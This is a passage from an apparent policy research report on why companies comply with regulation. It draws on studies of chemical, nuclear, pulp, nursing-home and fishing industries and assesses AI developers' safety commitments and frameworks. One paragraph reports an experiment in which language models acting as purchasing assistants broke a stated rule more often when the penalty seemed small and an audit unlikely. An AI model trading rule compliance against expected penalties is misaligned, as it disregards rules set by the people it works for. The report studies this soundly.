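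Managers who had wanted to cooperate then come to see the inspector as an opponent. They do the legal minimum, withhold information, appeal penalties and support political campaigns against the agency. For example, a regulator might require the same biological weapons test for every AI model, including one that only transcribes speech. The developer's safety staff could easily run the test, but might be less open the next time the regulator asked for help with a real problem.

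This spillover distinguishes Bardach and Kagan's theory from the others. If deterrence alone explains compliance, a pointless requirement should not affect how a company responds to a different rule with its own costs and penalties. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a badly fitted law can weaken a good one, but only because companies that break the first can no longer report breaches of the second. Under Bardach and Kagan's theory, even a company that obeys both laws may become uncooperative. Letting inspectors waive the requirement where it serves no purpose should restore cooperation, but companies could then press them to waive useful requirements too.

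Lawsuits are a poor measure of this resentment, at least in the United States. Kagan later called "adversarial legalism" the American way of law, and *Administrative Law as a Business Strategy* (2025) describes it as a style in which lawyers dominate dealings between government and private parties. An American company may sue over a rule that a similar company elsewhere would negotiate about, even if both find it equally unreasonable.

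### Postures towards the regulator

Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian social scientist, studies how much distance people put between themselves and an authority. In *Dancing with Tax Authorities* (2003), which builds on earlier research into nursing home inspections, she describes five "motivational postures":

- commitment, where people believe in the regulator's aims and feel obliged to help;
- capitulation, where they accept its authority and go along with it, without necessarily sharing its aims;
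- resistance, where they see it as unfair or overbearing and push back;
- disengagement, where they no longer care what it thinks of them;
- game-playing, where they treat the law as something to bend to their advantage.

A posture is an attitude, so it does not determine how a company behaves. A company can complain about a regulator and still follow every rule. A game-player may also never technically break one. Postures can differ within one developer, where the safety staff might be committed to a testing rule while the lawyers look for a definition of "model" that excludes the next release.

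Braithwaite's postures suggest a limit to Tyler's remedy of fair treatment. It should win back people who resist because they feel wronged, but do much less for those who are disengaged or playing games with the rules, since they do not want the regulator's approval. If a fair hearing improved compliance equally in all three groups, the postures would add little to Tyler's account.

### Oliver's five responses

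The management scholar Christine Oliver combined many of these influences in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991). She identifies five ways in which an organisation can respond to outside pressure:

- It can acquiesce, by following the demand out of habit, imitation or deliberate choice.
- It can compromise, by balancing competing demands, meeting part of them or bargaining.
- It can avoid the demand, by hiding non-compliance behind a show of conformity, keeping inspectors away from its core work or moving out of reach.
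- It can defy the demand, by ignoring it, contesting it or attacking those who make it.
- It can manipulate the source, by recruiting its critics, lobbying or trying to control the body that sets the standard.

In Oliver's scheme, symbolic compliance is mostly a form of avoidance. The scheme ties each response to ten conditions, which the table restates in plain terms.

| Condition | Acquiesce | Compromise | Avoid | Defy | Manipulate |
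|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in social standing from conforming | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Gain in efficiency from conforming | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Number of conflicting demands | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Dependence on those who make the demand | High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Fit with the organisation's goals | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Loss of freedom to make decisions | Low | Moderate | High | High | High |
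| Legal force behind the demand | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Spread of the practice among other organisations | High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Uncertainty in the environment | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| Ties between organisations in the field | High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |

Norm fit corresponds most closely to two of Oliver's ten conditions: how well a rule fits the organisation's goals and how widely the practice has spread. The expected penalty is part of a third condition, legal force, so Oliver treats deterrence as one influence among the ten.

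Her scheme is more useful for describing responses than for forecasting them. A law that required government permission before training would fit developers' goals poorly and remove much of their freedom to decide, both of which make defiance more likely. It would also have strong legal force, which makes acquiescence more likely. Oliver assigns no weights to the conditions, so they cannot be used to predict which response would follow. The columns for defiance and manipulation are also identical, so the conditions cannot be used to predict whether a company will break a rule openly or lobby against it. Her article is theoretical and does not test the predictions.

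### Symbolic structures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explains how symbolic compliance can become the accepted meaning of a law. Her *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) concerns American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure what they had to do to comply. Her argument, which she developed further in later work, has four steps:

1. The law is vague and regulators enforce it weakly, so employers look for a visible way to show that they are trying to comply.
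2. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend solutions such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures, and employers copy one another.
3. These structures become so common that a responsible employer is expected to have them.
4. Regulators and judges start to accept the structures as evidence of compliance, often without checking whether they reduce discrimination.

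Companies end up helping to define the law that is supposed to control them. Edelman and colleagues tested this last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures, such as grievance procedures, more often over time. Some of this deference may have been justified, because a grievance procedure can be symbolic and still help employees. The structures fail only if managers continue to discriminate while they are in place.

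Firms could shape the meaning of AI law in a similar way. If a statute required developers to take "reasonable" care against catastrophic risks, a court might ask whether a company had a safety framework, a risk committee and a responsible executive. Developers could then satisfy the law by adopting the same measures as their rivals. The law would seem to fit the industry's norms, but only because courts had used those norms to interpret it.

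Deterrence theory also predicts empty paperwork if judges reward it. But a company that thinks only of penalties should wait to adopt compliance structures until judges or inspectors reward them. In Edelman's account, companies adopt them earlier because professional advisers recommend them and rivals have them. The timing of adoption would therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Clear legal duties should also leave less room for symbolic compliance than vague ones, even if the fines are the same.

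### How to tell the explanations apart

Rules that conflict with industry norms usually also cost more to obey. If developers broke a limit on training more often than a duty to publish a safety framework, deterrence and norm conflict could each explain it. A fair test would compare two rules that have similar costs and expected penalties but differ in how well they fit the norms. Equal compliance with both would support deterrence, while better compliance with the rule that fits better would suggest that norms have an effect of their own.

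Researchers also have to estimate what a company stands to gain or lose by breaking a rule before they see how it responds. Otherwise they can attribute any unexpected compliance to a hidden risk to reputation and any unexpected breach to a hidden saving, so no response could disprove the deterrence account. Likewise, they need evidence other than resistance that a rule conflicted with a company's norms before they can use that conflict to explain the resistance.

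Researchers would learn more from varying one feature of a rule than from comparing different rules. A regulator could add a small fine in some regions but not others, or give only some companies a hearing before it adopts the rule. A hearing might change what companies know about the regulator's enforcement plans as well as how fair they think the rule is, so researchers would need to ask about both. Internal documents could also help, since a memo that compares the fine with the cost of compliance suggests a different motive from one that calls the rule pointless.

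Experiments on AI systems can easily isolate such changes. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) used twelve language models as purchasing assistants for a fictional company. Each model had to choose a printer toner supplier, and suppliers with an environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation but no fine, the models chose a certified supplier 69% of the time on average. The figure was 80% when the instructions said that competitors were adopting the standard, 92% when they described media coverage and 94% when they described pressure from community groups.

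The wording may account for much of this gap. The government version said only that a regulation covered such purchases and that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of it. When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the social pressure replaced the regulation or appeared alongside it. If both appeared, the models had two reasons to comply.

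One result resembles the Haifa experiment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always complied with the "requires" version when the instructions mentioned no penalty, but only 34% of the time when they mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit. When the fine was large and an audit likely, it again complied every time. The subjects were all language models, so these results are not direct evidence of how companies respond to rules.

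## What have compliance studies in other industries found?

Researchers have tested parts of these theories on factories, power stations, nursing homes and fishing boats. Few could run experiments. Most compared companies that had chosen to join a programme with companies that had not, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone joined.

### Companies that promised to audit themselves

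Companies that use the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy get a lower penalty and commit to policing their own conduct in future, but they could easily take the lower penalty and ignore the commitment. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which companies kept that commitment, using records of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

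Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if regulators had not explicitly threatened sanctions when they made it. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep it, so self-policing is a weak tool for reforming the companies that worry regulators most.

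Surveillance helped and threats did not, although deterrence needs both. One explanation is that a company that volunteers already wants to comply, and inspections keep it focused on doing so, while a company that promises under threat may mainly want the threat to end. If so, the threats resemble the fine at the Haifa day-care centres, which seemed to weaken parents' sense of obligation. But regulators choose whom to threaten, and if they chose companies they already suspected, those companies would probably have broken more promises anyway.

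The result also does not mean that penalties are useless. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Salzman, a commentator on the research, points to plentiful data linking large penalties to better compliance. Short herself suggests that activists can add to the surveillance, which would matter in industries that government inspectors rarely visit.

Toffel and Short (2011) also found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, that companies that disclosed their own violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators treated a disclosure as a sign of effective self-policing and moved enforcement resources away from those companies.

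That shift makes violation counts less reliable, because fewer inspections uncover fewer violations even if nothing has changed at the plant. Abnormal events that release toxic pollution are a better measure, since counting them doesn't depend on an inspector's visit. In a 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found that these events declined on average at facilities that had committed to self-policing. They found strong evidence of a decline at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at those with more problematic histories.

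The violations that companies disclosed were mostly minor. In the policy's early years, over 90% concerned reporting and record-keeping, while government inspectors more often found illegal emissions. Companies may find paperwork errors more easily, or they may disclose small violations to draw attention away from large ones. A large number of self-reports is therefore poor evidence that an industry reports its serious violations.

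Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes companies report themselves. Toffel and Short argued in 2007 that companies do so when they fear being caught, so a regulator has to spend money on enforcement to get them to participate. Another analysis of the same self-reporting policy found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased its use, although large companies used it more than small ones.

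Auditing may also have little lasting effect. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied hazardous waste producers in Michigan and found that audits did not significantly affect their long-term compliance. Their findings may differ from Toffel and Short's because they looked at rules on waste rather than air pollution.

### Responsible Care and the absence of sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on companies to police themselves, with no serious penalty for failing to comply. The US trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created it in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. According to Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, such codes have emerged only in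 industries that citizens and government distrust or regard as inherently unsafe.

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run programmes and employ specialists, but did not set emission levels. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could meet by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

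King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested the programme using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox took emissions data from the EPA's public register of toxic releases and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

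Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Large companies, those with well-known names and those that mainly made chemicals were also more likely to be members, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members did not improve faster than other companies after the programme began. Compared with 1987 to 1989, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. When King and Lenox compared individual facilities instead of companies, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and about 6 for members.

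Members also improved more slowly relative to their sectors, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed members down.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems that self-regulation programmes face. Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones, members may sign up without making the effort, and others may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing. All three arise because one company's failure harms the whole industry. *Policing Pollution*, a 1994 report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, also identified these collective action problems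 in Responsible Care.

King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. If members had already made the cheapest improvements by 1990, further cuts would also have been harder. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, and the industry's total emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. The programme may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it.

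Later studies had more mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. In a companion paper, they estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an industrial accident by about 69%.

These results are compatible if companies follow the parts of a code that serve their own interests. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its staff, while legal emissions mostly harm other people. This suggests that AI developers might follow an industry code on protecting their models from theft more faithfully than one on preventing harm to the public.

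Responsible Care has since acquired stronger checks. Basta, writing for *Chemical Processing*, says the programme later added mandatory compliance and auditing. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. The early findings therefore don't settle how well the programme works today.

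### The nuclear operators' institute

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power across the country, however well the other plants were run.

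The institute sent teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and grade it. It then revealed the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where the worst performers had to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

If a company still did not respond, the institute could appeal to its board of directors or to the regulator. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant for years, wrote to the owner's board to condemn the company's management, and its top executives soon left. King and Lenox add that the institute twice gave its assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

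Safety improved over the same period. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble in a plant, fell from more than seven per reactor per year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s.

Rees attributes much of the improvement to the institute, but he had no comparison group because every company with a nuclear plant belonged to it. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, and the figures do not show how much each of these contributed. Rees's interviews and documents are better evidence of how peers exerted pressure than of how much that pressure achieved.

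### What differed between the two programmes

The chemical and nuclear industries both acted after a disaster, and both feared for their collective reputation. Their programmes differed in several other ways.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies | Every US company with a nuclear plant |
| Assessment | Companies assessed themselves | Visiting teams inspected and graded each plant |
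| Pressure on poor performers | Embarrassment and offers of help | Grades revealed to peers, higher premiums, letters to the board |
| Competition | Companies competed for customers | Government regulation limited competition |
| Role of the regulator | Did not enforce the codes | Could inspect a plant and shut it down |

King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's later work, emphasize the regulator's role. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's performance and have no stake in the result. A trade association struggles to act as one because it is loyal to its members and because competition law often restricts the penalties that companies can impose on one another.

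Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, draws a different lesson from the nuclear institute. He cites it as an example of an industry adopting safety norms before regulators codified them, and he uses it to argue for rewarding AI developers that invest in safety. The institute did go beyond the existing rules, but the commission was already licensing reactors when the companies founded the institute. The case therefore doesn't show that an industry would go beyond the rules without a powerful regulator.

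Limited competition may matter less than the comparison suggests. When US states deregulated their electricity markets, about half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety improved after these sales. The new owners still belonged to the institute and answered to the commission, so her finding is little evidence of how companies would behave if they competed without such strong supervision.

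### Pulp mills and the social licence

In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied why some companies do more than the law requires. They compared emissions over time at 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia, and interviewed managers, regulators and activists.

They describe three "licences" that a mill needs to operate. The legal licence is its permits and the regulations that apply to it, the economic licence is the returns that lenders and shareholders demand, and the social licence is what neighbours, customers and activists will tolerate. The licences interact. Local residents who cannot stop a mill themselves may persuade a regulator to tighten its permit, and the mill may lose customers after bad publicity.

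Stricter regulation had forced all the mills to make large improvements, and their emissions had become much more similar. Most did better than their permits required. The remaining differences reflected managers' attitudes and pressure from communities and activists, and had little to do with the strictness of the local law. Some managers looked for environmental improvements, while others did only what regulators demanded.

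The economic licence limited how far even a committed manager could go. A mill could not spend heavily on equipment its competitors lacked unless it expected regulation or customers to reward the investment. Large improvements therefore usually followed a change in the law that applied to all mills.

With only 14 mills, the researchers could not reliably separate the effects of management, community pressure and regulation. The mills had also agreed to let them in, which the worst polluters might have refused. Social pressure works best on harms that neighbours can notice, such as a bad smell or discoloured water, but people living near an AI developer cannot tell whether it has skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

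A larger study of the same industry found a much stronger role for penalties. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward analysed 217 US pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this effect came from other mills, whose operators seem to have concluded that the regulator had become tougher. Warnings and other penalties without a fine had no detectable effect.

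Shimshack and Ward studied how often mills exceeded their legal limits, while Gunningham and colleagues mainly explained why some mills stayed further below those limits than others. Fines can stop violations, but they give a mill less reason to improve once it is safely within the limit.

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan later surveyed 233 US companies about penalties imposed on others. Of these, 89% could recall an enforcement action against another company, and 63% said they had done something about their own compliance as a result. Most were already complying, so the researchers concluded that news of a penalty mainly reassured them that rivals were not getting away with violations and reminded them to check their own procedures. Public enforcement therefore has a role even in an industry whose norms support the rule, because companies may stop complying if they think competitors go unpunished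 for breaking it.

### Inspectors' treatment of nursing homes

John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai studied Australian nursing homes after the federal government introduced 31 standards of care in 1987. They interviewed managers at 410 homes and compared their answers with the inspectors' ratings. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), they report that managers' beliefs about punishment did little to explain compliance. The perceived chance of detection had some effect, but the severity of the penalty did not.

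The way inspectors treated the homes seemed to matter more. Braithwaite had argued earlier that disapproval improves behaviour when it is respectful and leaves a way back to good standing. He calls this reintegrative shaming, and he argued that disapproval worsens behaviour when it brands someone as a bad person. Makkai and Braithwaite tested this in 1994 by following homes from one inspection to the next. Compliance improved by 39% where inspectors combined disapproval with respect and fell by about as much where they were stigmatising. Homes did less well under tolerant inspectors, who avoided expressing disapproval, than under respectful but critical ones.

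Another paper from the same project found that compliance later improved at homes whose managers felt inspectors had trusted them. This fits Tyler's account of fair procedure, with the advantage that the trust came before the improvement.

The government did not assign homes to inspectors at random, and the inspectors rated compliance themselves. A team that got on well with a manager might have given the home a better rating even if the care of residents hadn't changed. The managers also knew that the government paid much of their income and could withdraw it. The study shows how inspectors might use their power well, but not whether persuasion would work without it.

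### Deterrence and legitimacy at sea

Fisheries make it easier to compare the two motives, because a fisher can often make an immediate profit by breaking a rule far from any inspector. For *Blue Water Crime*, Kuperan and Sutinen surveyed 318 fishers in Peninsular Malaysia who were banned from fishing in a coastal zone. They compared a basic deterrence model, which included only the likelihood and severity of penalties, with broader models that added the legitimacy of the rule and other social and moral motives.

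Kuperan and Sutinen found that fishers' moral views and their opinion of the rule helped to explain who complied, even after accounting for the risk of punishment. Deterrence still mattered, so legitimacy seems to reduce how much enforcement a rule needs without eliminating that need.

The fishers reported their own violations and attitudes in the same survey. Someone who regularly fishes in a closed zone may decide afterwards that the ban is unfair, in which case the violation causes the opinion. The respondents were also individuals with their own boats and crews, and a large company may respond differently.

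### Reviews and randomised trials

Pooled evidence supports the main findings on sanctions and self-assessment. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined studies of corporate crime and found that single measures, such as a new law or a penalty, had weak or inconsistent effects. Regular inspections combined with advice and education appeared to reduce offences, and a mixture of measures had the largest effect. The studies defined corporate crime in very different ways, so an average across them is hard to interpret.

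Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides reviewed voluntary environmental programmes in 2008 and found that, on average, participants improved less than non-participants. Participants did worst in programmes that let companies monitor themselves. Responsible Care's early results were therefore not unusual.

Glenn Walters and P. Colin Bolger found in a 2019 meta-analysis that people who regard the law and its officials as legitimate tend to obey the law more. Most of the research they reviewed concerns individuals and the police, so it supports the findings on nursing homes only indirectly and provides no evidence about large companies.

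Some programmes look effective because of how they select their members. Arbel notes that workplaces in a voluntary US safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry averages. But a workplace needs a low injury rate to be admitted, so much of the gap would exist even if the programme did nothing.

Randomised trials avoid this problem. In California, officials chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They report that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no sign that the companies lost jobs or sales.

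More inspections do not always help, however. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double inspections of randomly selected plants. Compliance improved only slightly, they report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The extra inspections went to plants at random, while the regulator's normal inspections had concentrated on plants it suspected of extreme pollution.

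An earlier trial in Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

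That result refines King and Lenox's idea of an informed outsider, because an auditor can come from outside the company and still depend on it for the next contract. A third-party auditor would have the same conflict of interest if the AI developer being audited selected and paid them.

### How much norm fit explains

Responsible Care seems to have fit the chemical industry's norms closely. Chemical companies wrote it, publicly approved of it, and could meet much of it with modest changes. The nuclear institute's standards were further from existing practice, because many utilities had been running their reactors much as they ran their coal plants. Yet the nuclear companies appear to have changed more than the chemical companies did.

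Norm fit alone would predict the opposite, but this doesn't refute Acemoglu and Jackson, whose mechanism depends on partners who can see and report a breach. Responsible Care's members could rarely see inside one another's plants, and nobody would have punished a company they reported. Even a popular rule may achieve little when breaches are hard to see and go unpunished.

Toffel and Short's research offers better support for norm fit. The companies that kept their promise to police themselves were those with clean records, which were already close to what the law required. Still, a good record may also reflect competent managers or newer equipment, either of which would make compliance easier whatever the company thought of the rule.

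In all the successful cases, a regulator could penalize violators. The nuclear commission could close a plant, the EPA could impose the full penalty on a company that did not report its violations, and Australia could stop funding a nursing home. These cases do not show how much of the improvement would have occurred without public enforcement. To estimate that, researchers would need to observe an industry with strong peer pressure and no credible regulator, and none of these studies covered one.

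Few researchers measured how well a rule fit industry norms before it took effect, mainly because they started too late. Governments usually begin to collect data when a rule requires it, so no record exists of what companies did before. Later interviews cannot fill the gap, since managers may have come to approve of a practice because the law made it normal. Legislators also negotiate with industry and often drop the demands that companies dislike most, so researchers have few examples of severe conflict between rules and norms.

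The emissions register began more than two years before Responsible Care, so King and Lenox, unusually, knew what companies had been doing beforehand. But the codes set no emission level to compare that with, and the researchers had no survey of what managers thought companies ought to do. A proper test would need a record, made in advance, of the practice norm, the approval norm and exactly what the rule required. Researchers can collect all three now for AI safety rules that are still proposals.

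## Which safety practices are already norms among AI developers?

AI developers publish enough about their safety work for outsiders to document some of what they do. There is less evidence of what people in the industry approve of, and it comes from surveys, open letters and executives' public statements.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that these 16 companies had kept the commitments.

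The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. One indicator was whether outside experts had "red-teamed" the company's models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

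The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The table gives the average for each commitment and separates the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The last two columns average the individual company scores.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six Forum members | Ten other companies |
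|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% | 54% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reporting of flaws by third parties | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |

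Wang and colleagues give two different averages for the security of model weights. Their summary gives 17%, with the data company Palantir at 0%, but their detailed results give 23%, with Palantir at 100%. Model weight security has the lowest average in either case.

Wang and colleagues scored disclosure, so a zero means only that they found no adequate public document. A low score does not show that a company neglects security. Companies had promised to publish such information only under the public reporting commitment. They also have a good reason not to reveal how they guard their weights, since the details could help a thief. However, at least one company satisfied each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

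Watermarks and provenance labels help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. They were common among the eight companies whose models produced such content, which averaged about 84% for the practice. Six of those eight helped to run the coalition that sets the main technical standard for labelling content. Fourteen companies received full marks, but this figure can mislead because many of them received full marks for making no such models.

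All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the openness about capabilities to market forces. In McAdams and Rasmusen's terms, describing capabilities may be a convention rather than a norm, because it helps companies sell and they would do it even if nobody thought it right.

The overall average for red-teaming combines two very different groups of companies. All six Forum members documented red-teaming by their own staff, but Nvidia was the only other company that did. Internal red-teaming therefore looks like a practice norm among frontier developers but not among AI companies in general. A law that required it only of frontier developers would fit existing practice much better than one that covered the whole industry.

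Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not tell whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the commitments already suited how the early signatories worked. Similarly, companies that kept their promises under the Environmental Protection Agency's self-policing programme tended to have clean records already. Large companies may also score well just because they publish more documents of every kind.

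### Safety frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Publishing a framework is now a norm among the leading American developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one.

Publishing a safety framework is a weaker norm among other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), that promised a framework in connection with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made the promise. In mid-2026, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

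Developers that publish safety frameworks do not agree on what to put in them. Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 54%.

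These criteria describe an ideal, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals because they show which provisions most companies share and which only one or two have adopted.

Most companies have rules on who decides whether to develop or release a model and on what basis. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on this point. Nine monitor two to four categories of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

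Independent checks on these decisions are much rarer. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues point out that banks and nuclear operators have long used risk officers and internal audits, so AI developers could adopt them without developing new methods. Measurable limits on acceptable risk may be harder to introduce because the methods may not exist yet.

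A company may also do more in private than its framework promises, or less. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues scored only the wording of each framework, so failures like this did not affect their results.

### Practices that have spread or receded

Some frameworks now cover more risks but commit the company to less. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, but removed some of the detail that outsiders could have used to check its decisions. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three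 internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. It dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" throughout. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might simplify its public document while strengthening its internal process. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned from experience or lowered its standards.

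Transparency appears to have fallen as well. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their main models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

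Changes to the index could explain part of the fall. In 2025, the researchers added indicators and assessed some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek, which both scored poorly. They would have to apply the same questions to the same companies in both years to find out how much disclosure declined.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle of the index's 2025 ranking, although all five had done well on public reporting in Wang and colleagues' study. The White House commitment assessed in that study covered topics such as a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, whereas the index also covers training data, computing power and what happens after release, about which companies disclose less. Developers may therefore have a norm of describing their products but not of explaining how they made them.

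The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, grades a wider range of practices. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

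These grades partly reflect the institute's own views. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index is more useful for comparing companies than for deciding whether the industry deserves a passing grade.

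Small grade changes between editions also mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but the institute had added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and a new expert had joined the panel.

Participation in the institute's survey is a simpler measure of openness. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies took part in winter 2025. Five companies also responded in summer 2026, but xAI, which had answered before, did not.

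Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military use, but the Future of Life Institute describes how they gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Some limits remain. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

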